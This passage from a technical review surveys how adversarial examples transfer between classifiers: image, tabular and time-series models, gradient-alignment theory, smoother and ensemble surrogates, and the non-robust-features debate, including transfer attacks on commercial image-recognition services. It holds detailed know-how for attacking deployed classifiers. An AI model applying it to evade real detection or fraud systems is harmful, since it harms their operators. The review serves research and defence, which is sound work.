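| DenseNet-121 (convolutional) | 49.0% | 84.6% | 92.9% |
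| VGG-16 (convolutional) | 40.9% | 85.4% | 91.5% |
| Inception-v3 (convolutional) | 12.2% | 42.5% | 55.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | 2.3% | 13.4% | 9.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | 1.0% | 4.8% | 2.7% |

Attacks made with linear backpropagation almost always transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 and VGG-16, but they rarely transfer to the two ViTs, where the skip gradient method does better. Both methods improve greatly on PGD, but neither makes ResNet-50 a good surrogate for a ViT. The choice of target models can therefore affect both how serious transfer looks and which attack looks best.

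PGD examples computed on ViT-B/16 fooled one of the spiking networks 57.3% of the time. ResNet-50 examples fooled it less often (53.8%), even though it was converted from a convolutional network, the same family as ResNet-50. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the fragility of spiking networks, whose outputs can change a lot after a tiny change in the input. A high transfer rate to such a network is therefore weak evidence that it resembles the surrogate.

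To avoid relying on a few convenient targets, the researchers also counted how many examples fooled all 18 models. With PGD, at most 0.4% of the examples from any surrogate did so. The best combination of surrogate and attack reached 5.56%. It used ViT-B/16 and an attack that randomly resizes and pads the image before each gradient calculation. The researchers also tested targeted attacks, drawing the wrong label at random. These worked about as well on the surrogate as untargeted attacks, but their transfer rates were near zero for most models and attacks.

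The study confirmed that Pay No Attention helps. Adding it to PGD on ViT-B/16 raised the fooling rate on ResNet-50 from 10.2% to 16.7%, and adding it to the resizing attack raised the rate from 36.7% to 51.1%. The gains were smaller on some transformers. Adding it to the momentum attack lowered the rate from 18.7% to 18.3% on Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows.

### Tables of data

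Banks, hospitals and security firms often classify rows in a table. Each column has its own meaning and limits, so an attacker cannot, for example, submit a loan application with a negative salary. Decision trees still compete strongly with neural networks on such data, so whether attacks transfer between the two matters in practice.

Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) tested nine classifiers in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*. Five were neural networks designed for tables. Two combined many decision trees: a random forest, whose trees vote, and XGBoost, which adds trees one at a time to correct earlier errors. The other two, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, were tabular foundation models. These are transformers that read labelled example rows along with the row to classify, and they need no further training for a new task.

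The attack first took gradient steps and then searched for better changes, keeping to the rules that link the columns. Trees have no usable gradient, so the attack could only use the search on them. For a set of credit applications, the table shows the percentage of attacked rows from one class that each target still classified correctly. Lower percentages mean stronger attacks. VIME and STG are two of the neural networks.

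| Attack computed on | VIME | STG | Random forest | XGBoost | TabPFNv2 | TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 67.1 | 66.0 | 64.6 | 67.9 | 59.6 | 59.6 |
| VIME | 2.8 | 62.1 | 6.5 | 10.2 | 9.9 | 8.8 |
| STG | 56.4 | 52.6 | 55.4 | 58.5 | 52.1 | 52.2 |
| Random forest | 53.4 | 63.8 | 27.5 | 42.1 | 34.6 | 35.8 |
| XGBoost | 50.7 | 63.8 | 39.2 | 10.3 | 28.8 | 29.7 |
| TabPFNv2 | 47.5 | 65.0 | 30.8 | 32.7 | 9.2 | 22.7 |
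| TabICL | 55.5 | 65.0 | 34.8 | 36.8 | 26.0 | 10.1 |

VIME, a neural network, was a far better surrogate for either tree model than the other tree model was. Attacks built on VIME even beat the direct attack on the random forest, leaving it with 6.5% accuracy rather than 27.5%. The direct attack was weak because it had to search without a gradient. The search also tries to keep the perturbation small, which may weaken transfer, as it did on MNIST.

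Transfer between the two models was also strongly asymmetric, since adversarial examples crafted on XGBoost left VIME with 50.7% accuracy. STG was a poor surrogate and was also hard to fool. An attacker who used it as the surrogate would have concluded that the other models were fairly safe.

How well a surrogate's examples transferred on one dataset did not predict how well they transferred on another. On a phishing-detection dataset of web addresses, VIME examples lowered the random forest's accuracy from 95.9% to 80.5%. Examples from each of the two foundation models transferred poorly to the other, lowering its accuracy from about 97% to about 67% or 68%. Examples from RLN, another of the neural networks, lowered TabICL's accuracy to 17.5%, slightly below the 20.3% after the direct attack.

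Foundation models are convenient surrogates because the attacker only has to supply example rows. On a set of intensive-care records, adversarial examples made with TabICL lowered the random forest's accuracy from 49.3% to 27.7% and XGBoost's from 80.4% to 56.7%. Djilani and colleagues also attacked a foundation model using a copy that had only a tenth of its example rows. On the medical data, the attack worked almost as well as with all the rows. On the credit data, a fresh sample from the same source worked better than the exact rows the target used.

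### Time series with labels

Time-series classifiers assign a label to a whole recording, such as a heartbeat or the light spectrum of a coffee bean. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (2019), Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues attacked a ResNet adapted to such data on 85 public datasets. With ε = 0.1, white-box FGSM reduced its accuracy by 43.2% on average and BIM reduced it by 56.89%. In one case, a small perturbation made the network classify cheap Robusta beans as expensive Arabica.

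Ismail Fawaz and colleagues also report that adversarial time series computed on one network architecture transfer to others, so transfer is not limited to images. Networks trained on short recordings were harder to fool, and the dataset with the shortest recordings, 24 readings each, was the second hardest to attack. They attribute this to the smaller total perturbation that a short series allows.

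### The pattern and its exceptions

In most of these experiments, adversarial examples transfer better within a family of classifiers than between families, and transfer between two families is stronger in one direction than in the other. Examples also usually make a second model predict the attacker's chosen label far less often than they make it predict any wrong label. Each of these patterns has exceptions.

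Family is only a rough guide to a good surrogate. On ImageNet, examples made on the smaller ResNet fooled the smaller BiT 55.3% of the time, compared with 28.0% for examples made on the larger BiT. On CIFAR-10, examples from a ViT fooled the smaller BiT 42.5% of the time, compared with 22.5% for examples from a ResNet, even though the ResNet and the BiT are both convolutional. The ViT and the BiT had similar pretraining, which may have mattered more than architecture in that case, but on ImageNet the ResNet was a better surrogate than the ViT. Even within one architecture, transfer can differ between image sizes. Examples from ViT-L-16 with 224-pixel inputs fooled a version with 512-pixel inputs 64.5% of the time, and the rate in the other direction was 43.4%.

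ViTs are not always the better surrogates either. On CIFAR-100, ResNet examples fooled every ViT that Mahmood and colleagues tested more often than ViT examples fooled the ResNets. Between the smaller ResNet and ViT-L-16, the rates were 15.3% from ResNet to ViT and 9.9% in the other direction. An attacker therefore cannot pick the better surrogate from the architectures alone, and a defender cannot infer transfer in one direction from transfer in the other.

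The gap between targeted and untargeted attacks is the most consistent of the three findings on ImageNet, although attacking several networks at once narrows it. The gap depends on having many wrong labels to choose from. The tabular tasks had only two labels, so any error gave the attacker the label they wanted.

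## What decides whether a perturbation carries to a second model?

A model's family is only a rough guide to transfer, so researchers have looked for measurable properties of the two models that predict it better. The most useful measure comes from comparing the models' input gradients at the same input. Goodfellow and colleagues had already linked transfer to gradients that point in similar directions. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) expressed this link as a formula and tested it.

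### The first-order argument

Let ℓ be the target's loss and g_t its gradient at the clean input x. For a small perturbation δ,

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + δ·g_t,

where δ·g_t is the sum of each change multiplied by the matching entry of the gradient. The approximation is first-order, meaning that it treats the loss as a straight slope around x and ignores curvature.

The attacker knows only the surrogate's gradient, g_s. Under an L2 budget ε, the perturbation that raises the surrogate's loss fastest is δ = ε·g_s/‖g_s‖, where ‖·‖ is the L2 length. Putting this δ into the approximation gives the loss it adds to the target:

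ε (g_s·g_t)/‖g_s‖ = ε ‖g_t‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attack follows g_t itself and adds ε‖g_t‖. Dividing the first by the second gives

transfer ratio = cos θ = (g_s·g_t)/(‖g_s‖ ‖g_t‖).

This cosine is the gradient alignment. At 1, the transfer attack raises the target's loss as much as the white-box attack does. At 0, it has no effect on the loss, and below 0 it lowers the loss.

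The two toy forecasters from the first section had weights (−0.2, 0.4, 0.8) and (0.1, 0.2, 0.7). Both forecast too high, so the gradient of each one's absolute error equals its weights. The cosine similarity between the two gradients is 0.92, so under an L2 budget a transfer attack adds 92% as much error as a white-box attack would.

Under an L∞ budget, the attacker uses only the signs of g_s, and the ratio becomes

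Σ sign(g_s,i)·g_t,i / Σ |g_t,i|.

Here the surrogate must have the right sign on the inputs the target is most sensitive to. For the toy pair this gives (−0.1 + 0.2 + 0.7)/1.0 = 0.8, the four-fifths found earlier.

These ratios are exact only while the loss is linear. Measuring the toy target's squared error instead of its absolute error lowers the L2 ratio from 0.92 to 0.87. Curvature matters far more in large networks. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (Ma, Farahmand and colleagues, 2023) measured it for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet using the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. This eigenvalue, which gives the curvature in the most sharply curved direction, averaged 4.16, while the gradient's length averaged 0.056. At those values, curvature could matter as much as slope once a perturbation reaches an L2 length of about 0.03.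 A budget of 4/255 per value on a 224 × 224 colour image allows a length of about 6. At realistic budgets, the formula is therefore at best a guide to which surrogates work better than others.

### Three quantities

Demontis and colleagues derived three measures from this analysis:

- The *size of the target's input gradient*, ‖g_t‖ for an L2 budget, limits how much loss any attack can add, whichever surrogate it comes from.
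- The *gradient alignment* determines how much of that loss a particular surrogate can add.
- The *variability of the surrogate's loss surface* is the variance of the loss at a given input across surrogates trained on different samples of the same data. If it is high, the attack may climb a peak that exists only because of the particular sample, and the target will have no peak there.

They tested these measures on images of the digits 8 and 9. The target and the surrogate trained on separate sets of 5,900 images, and the attacker made no queries. They used six kinds of classifier, each in a simple and a complex version. For most kinds, they made the simple version by using stronger regularisation, a training penalty that discourages extreme weights. They repeated the experiment ten times with different splits of the data.

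For every kind of classifier that the researchers could attack with gradients, the complex version had larger gradients and made more errors under white-box attack. But gradient size was not a reliable way to compare different kinds of classifier, because the complex logistic regression had the largest gradients and was not the most vulnerable.

Simple models were better surrogates on average, and their loss surfaces varied less. Attacks built on them transferred about as well when they were trained on only a fifth of the surrogate data. Alignment also had a statistically significant correlation with transfer, measured as the ratio of the target's error under the transfer attack to its error under a white-box attack. The main findings held on a collection of Android apps, where the attacker could only add features to malicious apps.

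The theory doesn't cover random forests because they have no gradient, yet attacks from most other digit models fooled them easily. In one tree, the researchers found a node that checked whether a pixel exceeded 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An L2 attack changes almost every pixel slightly, so it is likely to cross a threshold like this on every path through a tree. The forests were much more robust on the app data, where the attack changed only a few features. In Djilani and colleagues' 2025 experiments on tabular data, attacks computed on a neural network sharply reduced the accuracy of tree models, which also needs an explanation other than gradient alignment.

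Gradient alignment cannot explain the asymmetry between families either, because the cosine between two models' gradients is the same whichever model is the surrogate. When examples from a ViT fool a BiT far more often than the reverse, the difference must have another cause, such as how easily each target's prediction changes or how rough each surrogate's loss surface is.

### How well alignment predicts transfer

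In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) measured how strong the relationship is on larger networks. They used many training methods to train ResNet-18 surrogates on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 surrogates on ImageNette, a ten-label subset of ImageNet. For each target and perturbation budget, they correlated properties of the surrogates with the percentage of each surrogate's PGD examples that fooled the target.

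Transfer success correlated with gradient alignment at 0.59 to 0.92 on CIFAR-10 and 0.72 to 0.86 on ImageNette. It correlated with the surrogate's smoothness, meaning low curvature of its loss, at 0.41 to 0.77. Together, the two accounted for 69% to 92% of the variance in success rates. The surrogate's accuracy had almost no relationship with transfer, but all the surrogates were fairly accurate, so this is weak evidence about inaccurate ones.

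On CIFAR-10, alignment mattered less as the budget grew, and smoothness mattered more. With VGG-16 as the target, the correlation for alignment fell from 0.92 at a budget of 4/255 to 0.82 at 16/255, while the correlation for smoothness rose from 0.61 to 0.77. This fits the first-order argument, because alignment at the clean input describes the start of the perturbation's path, and the surrogate's gradient remains useful farther from that input only if it changes slowly.

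Each correlation was calculated across surrogates with the same architecture but different training. The results therefore support using alignment to rank training methods, but they are weaker evidence that it can rank model families.

Gradient alignment is also a poor guide to the absolute level of transfer. Ma and colleagues found an average cosine of only 0.043 between the gradients of their ResNet-50 and a ResNet-18, yet 44.5% of the PGD examples computed on the ResNet-50 fooled ResNet-18 models at a budget of 4/255. That cosine is still well above the value of about 0.003 that is typical for two random directions among 150,528 pixel values. A white-box attack may also raise the loss so far beyond what is needed to change a label that a small fraction of its effect is enough to fool the second model. The cosine also describes the gradient only at the first of the many points PGD passes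 through.

### A lower bound on transfer

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also give a theoretical minimum for the probability of transfer. They adapted it from work on defences that train models to have dissimilar gradients. A transfer counts as successful if both models classify the clean input correctly and both misclassify the perturbed one. The bound uses the following quantities, with subscripts s for the surrogate and t for the target:

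- 1 − α is the minimum probability that the perturbation fools the surrogate.
- γ_s and γ_t are the models' error rates on clean inputs.
- S is the lowest gradient alignment between the models on any input in the data distribution.
- σ_s and σ_t are the largest Hessian eigenvalues of each model's loss over the data. The paper calls this quantity smoothness, although a smaller value means a smoother model.
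- c_s and c_t are distances along each model's gradient, and they depend on σ_s and σ_t.

c_s is the smallest value, over the data, of a ratio computed for the surrogate. The numerator is the surrogate's lowest loss for any wrong label at the perturbed input, minus its loss for the correct label at the clean input, minus σ_s·ε²/2. The denominator is the gradient's length. c_t is the largest value of the same ratio for the target, with σ_t·ε²/2 added instead of subtracted.

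The argument has three steps. First, a perturbation that fools the surrogate must extend at least c_s along the surrogate's gradient. Second, two directions with cosine S are √(2 − 2S) apart, so the same perturbation extends at least c_s − ε√(2 − 2S) along the target's gradient. Third, a perturbation that extends at least c_t along the target's gradient is certain to fool the target. Combining these steps gives

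P(transfer) ≥ (1 − α) − (γ_s + γ_t) − [ε(1 + α) − c_s(1 − α)]/(ε − c_t) − [ε(1 − α)/(ε − c_t)]·√(2 − 2S),

provided that c_t is smaller than ε.

The first term is larger when the attack fools the surrogate more reliably. The second subtracts the inputs that either model already gets wrong. The third shrinks as the surrogate becomes smoother, because a lower σ_s raises c_s. The last is a penalty for misaligned gradients, and it is zero when S = 1.

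The bound is useful only for models whose gradients are very similar. Suppose both models are perfectly accurate, the attack always fools the surrogate, c_s equals the whole budget, and c_t is zero, so that the slightest push in the right direction fools the target. The bound then reduces to 1 − √(2 − 2S), which is positive only if S is above 0.5. The average alignment between an ordinary ResNet-18 and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 was 0.141, and the bound uses the lowest alignment, which can be no higher than the average. Even 0.141 gives a minimum probability of −0.31, which is uninformative. In practice, 42% of the examples fooled VGG-16 at 4/255, and 91% did at 16/255.

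The bound is so loose because it assumes the worst case at each step, including that all the disagreement between the two gradients works against the attacker. It identifies which properties should help transfer, but the evidence that they do comes from the experiments.

### Why a little robustness helps

Adversarial training is a defence in which a model trains on adversarial examples computed against itself as it learns. Earlier research had found that a model lightly trained this way is a better surrogate than an ordinary one. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that transfer rises and then falls as the training budget increases.

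They explain this by the two properties in the bound, smoothness and alignment. Adversarial training penalises any rise in the loss within distance ε of a training input. Near a minimum of the loss, the gradient is close to zero, so the largest rise is about ½σε², where σ is the largest Hessian eigenvalue. Penalising this rise therefore lowers the curvature. In their measurements, curvature dropped steeply as the training budget ε first increased and then levelled off, while alignment with ordinary targets fell gradually throughout. A small budget therefore adds much smoothness with little loss of alignment, while a large one reduces alignment further for almost no extra smoothness.

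Attacks on image-recognition services run by Alibaba and Baidu showed the same pattern. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, untargeted examples from an ordinary ResNet-50 succeeded 18.6% of the time against Alibaba's service. The rate was 35.0% with a surrogate adversarially trained at an L2 budget of 1 and 15.6% with one trained at a budget of 5. Against Baidu's service, the three rates were 30.0%, 38.2% and 22.2%. The best training budget depends on the attack, however. At 16/255, the surrogate trained at a budget of 5 beat the ordinary one on Alibaba's service, by 60.0% to 52.2%.

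The reason alignment falls is less certain. The researchers suggest that adversarial examples are unlike natural images, so a model trained on them learns from a different data distribution than the target did. To test this, they altered the training data in other ways, such as by blending pairs of images or replacing firm labels with probabilities. Alignment generally fell, and usually fell further when the alteration was stronger. This is consistent with their explanation, though each alteration may also affect the gradients for other reasons.

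These experiments help separate the effects of smoothness and alignment. The table shows results for ResNet-18 surrogates and VGG-16 targets on CIFAR-10. The two penalties discourage large input gradients, one for the loss and the other for the network's raw outputs. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) steers training towards weights that can shift slightly without raising the loss much.

| Training of the surrogate | Alignment with VGG-16 | Fooled at 4/255 | Fooled at 8/255 |
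|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.141 | 42.3% | 71.4% |
| Softened labels | 0.047 | 28–29% | 45–47% |
| Penalty on loss gradient | 0.139 | 55.6% | 93.2% |
| Penalty on output gradient | 0.185 | 65.8% | 91.3% |
| SAM | 0.196 | 64.3% | 94.1% |
| SAM with output penalty | 0.219 | 70.1% | 96.6% |

Softened labels made the surrogate smoother but much less aligned, and transfer fell. Penalizing the loss gradient also made it smoother but barely changed alignment, and transfer rose sharply. Neither smoothness nor alignment is therefore enough to predict transfer by itself. SAM also beat the loss-gradient penalty here despite giving a less smooth model, which counts against choosing the smoothest surrogate available, the approach Demontis and colleagues had broadly recommended. On ImageNette, however, both penalties usually beat SAM. Combining SAM with a penalty generally worked best on both datasets.

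### Momentum and varied inputs

An attacker can also improve transfer without retraining the surrogate. The momentum method, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total m of past gradients. At each step it computes

m ← μm + g_s/‖g_s‖₁,

where ‖g_s‖₁ is the sum of the gradient's absolute values and μ sets how much of the past to keep. It then moves every input value by a fixed amount in the direction of the sign of m. Input diversity, the random resizing and padding that Yu and colleagues tested, instead makes the perturbation work on many versions of the image.

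Both methods change the path of the attack but not the models, so the gradient alignment at the clean input stays the same. Momentum carries the attack past small peaks in the surrogate's loss, and input diversity blurs these peaks by averaging over slightly different images. Both therefore have an effect similar to that of a smoother surrogate.

If that explanation is right, these methods should help most where the surrogate's loss surface is rough, and their gains do vary widely. In Zhang, Hu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, momentum raised transfer rates for an ordinary ResNet-18 by only about 2 to 6 percentage points, not much more than the variation between training runs. In Wei and colleagues' tests, it nearly doubled transfer between ViTs. Input diversity has often done better than momentum. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and perturbations of at most 8/255, Ma and colleagues fooled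 Inception-v3 59.1% of the time with momentum and 77.8% with input diversity, but the rates against ViT-B/16 were only 25.2% and 27.5%.

Momentum and input diversity still help when the surrogate is smoother, so they do more than make up for a rough one. Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested this with ViT-B/16 as the surrogate and six convolutional targets, at a budget of 16/255. PGD alone fooled the targets 39% of the time on average. Adding momentum and input diversity raised this to 67%, and using PGD on a ViT trained with SAM raised it to 61%. Doing both gave 88%, so the benefits largely add up. The SAM model was less accurate than the ordinary one, at 80.2% against 84.5%. It was also trained on ImageNet alone, without the larger dataset and heavy image alterations used for the ordinary model, so SAM may not explain all of the gain from switching surrogates.

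### Several surrogates at once

An attacker with several surrogate models can follow the average of their gradients. Averaging tends to cancel the parts specific to one model and keeps the parts the models share, so the average should align better with the target's gradient than any single surrogate's gradient does.

The first-order theory gives the size of this gain in a simple case. Suppose that K surrogates have gradients of equal length, each with cosine c to the target's gradient and cosine r to one another's. The average gradient then has a cosine to the target's of

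c·√(K / (1 + (K − 1)r)).

If c and r are both 0.14, using four surrogates raises the alignment from 0.14 to 0.23, and adding more cannot raise it above 0.37. If the surrogates are nearly identical, r is close to 1 and adding more barely raises the alignment. The attacker therefore needs surrogates that differ from each other but still resemble the target.

Ma and colleagues compared single ResNets with a pair:

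| Surrogate | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | Inception-v3 | Swin | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 58.9% | 67.1% | 50.2% | 30.9% | 19.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 64.9% | 75.9% | 49.6% | 29.0% | 22.6% |
| Both | 75.9% | 85.4% | 60.1% | 27.1% | 10.9% |

Attacks built on the two ResNets together worked better than attacks built on either one alone against the other convolutional networks, but worse against the two transformers. This is probably because the ResNets share gradient features that are partly specific to convolutional networks, so averaging over both strengthens a direction that has little effect on transformers. The researchers chose test images separately for each pair of models, which may explain some of the differences.

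An ensemble can also do worse than its best member if the other models lack the properties that make that one a good surrogate. Zhang, Hu and colleagues took a surrogate trained with SAM, continued training it without SAM at a high learning rate, and attacked the resulting series of models together. Transfer to VGG-16 at 4/255 fell from 65.0% for the original model to 57.2% for the series. When they continued the training with SAM instead, transfer rose to 69.5%.

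### Aligning the surrogate with another model

The target's gradient is hidden, so an attacker cannot train a surrogate to match it directly. Ma and colleagues used a third model, which they call a witness, as a stand-in for the target. They fine-tuned the surrogate for one pass through the training data to make its output probabilities resemble the witness's, then attacked the surrogate as usual.

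Aligning a ResNet-50 with a ResNet-18 changed both of the properties that matter in the theory. The cosine between their gradients rose from 0.043 to 0.096, and the ResNet-50's largest Hessian eigenvalue fell from 4.16 to 1.25. At a budget of 4/255, transfer to two networks not used in the alignment also rose, from 43.5% to 67.9% for VGG-19 and from 36.1% to 55.2% for Inception-v3. The aligned ResNet-50 was also a better surrogate than the original ResNet-50 and ResNet-18 attacked together, fooling VGG-19 90.6% of the time compared with 75.9% in the ensemble test above.

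Alignment and smoothness improved together in this experiment, so its results do not establish which was responsible. Results with other witnesses suggest that resemblance to the witness does not fully explain transfer. After the ResNet-50 was aligned with a ViT-B/16, its perturbations transferred worse to every target, including other ViT-B/16 models, for which the rate fell from 18.9% to 17.7%. Aligning a ViT-B/16 with a ResNet-50 raised its transfer rate to ViT-T/16, a smaller transformer, from 36.4% to 79.9%. Aligning it with another ViT-B/16 raised the rate only to 60.5%.

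Ma and colleagues suggest that a ViT can learn a convolutional network's features more easily than the reverse. The work on little robustness offers another possible explanation. The ViTs had trained on blended images and softened labels, both of which reduce gradient alignment, while the ResNets had trained on simpler data. A ViT that learns from a ResNet's outputs on lightly altered images may lose some of this effect on its gradients, and a ResNet that learns from a ViT may acquire it. Fine-tuning a ViT on the simpler data without a witness would help separate the two explanations.

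The size of the witness (the model that the source model is aligned with) affected transfer more than the number of witnesses did. Aligning the ResNet-50 with a ResNet-18 increased transfer against VGG-19 by 24 percentage points, while aligning it with the larger ResNet-101 increased transfer by fewer than 4. Using four ResNet-18 witnesses instead of one added less than 1 more point. The researchers think small models have less capacity to learn features that other models do not share.

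Alignment also improved every attack method tested with it, but success rates still differed widely between model families. With input diversity and a budget of 8/255, perturbations made on the aligned ResNet-50 fooled Inception-v3 93.2% of the time and ViT-B/16 only 36.2%.

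## Why do separately trained models share weaknesses at all?

Gradient alignment predicts transfer fairly well, but it doesn't explain why two networks that start from different random weights end up with similar input gradients. One answer is that the training data contain fragile patterns that any accurate model will learn. Other researchers have studied how close the models' decision boundaries lie to each other, and how networks store more concepts than they have dimensions.

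### Fragile patterns in the data

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known version of the first answer. It defines a feature as any function that turns an input into a number, such as a score for how furry an image looks. A feature is *useful* if it correlates with the correct label, and *robust* if it still does so after the worst perturbation within the budget. Here, a *non-robust feature* is one that is useful on clean data but loses that correlation under attack. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so a classifier learns both robust and non-robust features.

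Their theoretical model shows how this could align gradients. It has two classes of points, centred on μ and −μ, with the same covariance matrix Σ. The best classifier is linear, with weights Σ⁻¹μ. Suppose there are two uncorrelated inputs. The first averages +1 or −1 depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 1, and the second averages +0.1 or −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Both separate the classes equally well, but their weights are 1 and 10. A typical positive point, (1, 0.1), scores 1 + 1 = 2. An attacker allowed to move each input by 0.2 can change the point to (0.8, −0.1), which scores 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 and gets the wrong label.

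The second input is the non-robust feature. The weights depend only on the data, so a model trained on a separate sample would learn nearly the same weights, and the same perturbation would fool it.

### The relabelling experiment

To test whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled to a person:

1. Train an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.
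2. For each training image, pick the next label in the list as the target, so that every dog gets the target "frog".
3. Run targeted PGD, with an L2 budget of 0.5, until the ResNet-50 predicts the target.
4. Store the perturbed image with the target as its label.
5. Train a new network from scratch on the stored images alone, then test it on clean images with their correct labels.

The perturbations change pixel values by a root mean square of at most about 2.3 on the 0–255 scale, so the dogs still look like dogs. A person who learned from these images would call every dog a frog and fail the test. The new network nevertheless classified 43.7% of the clean images correctly, where guessing would give 10%. When the researchers drew the targets at random, so that the visible content carried almost no information about the label, accuracy was 63.3%. On a nine-label version of ImageNet, accuracy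 was 64.4% with fixed targets and 87.9% with random ones. The perturbations evidently contained something that helps to recognise real frogs.

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) suggested instead that the attack adds faint traces of robust features and the new network learns from those. With random targets, Goh found that robust features could account for at least 23.5% accuracy, out of 88%. This objection applies less to the version with fixed targets, because the dog's own robust features consistently point to the wrong answer there, and faint traces of a frog would have to outweigh them. The network trained on that version gave 43.7% of clean images the correct label and only 16.2% the shifted label (dog as "frog").

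Ilyas and colleagues repeated the last step of the experiment with five architectures. The better an architecture learned from the ResNet-50's perturbations, the more often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled an ordinary model of that architecture. This also held for targeted attacks. Five architectures and one surrogate are a small sample, but the result is what one would expect if transfer depends on two models being able to use the same fragile patterns.

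### Adversarial examples that don't transfer

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attacker can also avoid the shared patterns. He trained one ResNet-18 to attack and ten more as references, all on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. His attack minimises

L(f, x, t) + average of L(f_i, x, y),

where f is the attacked network, t the target label, f_i the reference networks and y the correct label. The first term pushes f towards the wrong label while the second holds the other ten at the right one. Ensemble attacks keep what the models share, whereas this loss removes it.

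He then tested the examples on a newly trained ResNet-18 and repeated the relabelling experiment with them. An example counts as transferring here only if the new network predicts the target label.

| Attack | Fools f | Transfers | Relabelling: accuracy on correct labels | Relabelling: accuracy on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
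| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

His examples fooled f almost as often as PGD's did, but they did not transfer. A new network trained on them learned nothing about the target label. Instead, it learned to match the visible content to the shifted labels, as a person would. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features, and that this result fits the trend they had found across architectures. Both sides agree that PGD examples transfer because the gradient includes a component shared between models, and that a model also has many weaknesses that other models need not share.

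However, the PGD rows weaken one part of the reply. Ilyas and colleagues argued that if PGD added only small traces of the target's features, the new network would mostly learn the shifted labels. In Nakkiran's L∞ replication, the network did mostly learn the shifted labels, by 40.4% to 23.7%. It still learned something from the fragile patterns, but how much they influence it relative to visible content depends on the attack.

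Nakkiran also built a task in which the data have no fragile patterns. Each image is all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On pixels that run from about −1 to 1, a linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 trained until it memorised the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test image after shifts of 0.01 per pixel. Overfitting alone can therefore make a model vulnerable, but this experiment did not test transfer.

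Researchers also dispute whether non-robust features are real features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) assumes that if they were as useful as natural image features, a model could learn good general representations from them alone. Transfer doesn't require them to meet that standard, because two classifiers trained for the same task can share a fragile pattern even if it is useless for anything else.

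### How many directions two models share

FGSM follows a single direction, but many others may also fool a model. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) counts how many mutually perpendicular perturbations would work on the same input. The paper looks for directions whose cosine with the gradient is at least α, the fraction of a full gradient step's effect that is enough to fool the model. The squared cosines of perpendicular directions with any one vector sum to at most 1, so at most 1/α² perpendicular directions can meet this threshold. If a fifth of the full effect is enough, the limit is 25.

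On MNIST, with an L2 budget of 5, they found an average of 44.28 such directions for a fully connected network, and 24.87 of these also fooled a second, deeper one. Random combinations of the directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. The overlap was much smaller between two convolutional networks, where they found 15.18 directions for the first and only 2.24 transferred to the second.

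These counts depend heavily on the budget. By the 1/α² rule, 44 directions means about 15% of the full step's effect would have been enough, and doubling the budget would roughly quadruple the count. Every direction is also constructed to align partly with the surrogate's gradient, so the overlap partly reflects gradient alignment. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that the shared directions correspond to non-robust features that both models use.

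Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance between models' decision boundaries, the surfaces where models change their answers. In the adversarial direction, one neural network's boundary was on average 1.64 from the digit, and a second network's boundary was only 0.32 from the first. The gap was 0.63 when the second network had undergone adversarial training. A perturbation of length 5 easily crosses both boundaries in either case. In random directions and in directions towards another class, the boundaries of most pairs of models, including pairs from different families, were also closer to each other than to the data. This fits the early MNIST result of Szegedy and colleagues, in which enlarging the perturbations made them transfer far more often. The boundary measurements describe the similarity between models but not its cause.

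### A condition for transfer, and a task where it fails

The same paper does give a cause for one simple kind of perturbation, which moves an input towards the average of the other class. An attacker can compute it from the data alone, without a surrogate model. Tramèr and colleagues write a two-class model as f(x) = w·φ(x) + b, where φ turns the input into internal features, and prove that the perturbation will fool the model on some inputs if two conditions hold. First, w must align closely enough, given the model's error rate, with the difference between the class averages in feature space. Second, moving an input towards the other class's average must move its features mainly towards that class's average in feature space.

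They tested this on the digits 3 and 7, with perturbations of length 4:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after the shift | Second condition holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% | Yes |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% | Yes |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% | Yes |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% | No |

All four models met the first condition, and other linear and quadratic models that didn't meet it had low accuracy. So on this task, any accurate linear model and any accurate quadratic model share a weakness, regardless of who trained them. The guarantee is weak because it means only that the models will misclassify some inputs. The convolutional network misclassified 24% of the shifted digits even though it didn't meet the second condition.

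The researchers then altered the images so that transfer would fail. They gave two centre pixels opposite signs in every 3 and matching signs in every 7. A linear model cannot use this signal because neither pixel is informative alone, but a quadratic model can multiply the two pixels and identify the digit from the product. Before the change, adversarial examples transferred between the two models more than 60% of the time. Afterwards, ordinary gradient attacks still fooled the linear model and flipping a sign in the centre fooled the quadratic model, but neither perturbation transferred. Both models were accurate and fragile, so those properties are not enough for transfer unless the models also rely on some of the same patterns.

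### Features in superposition

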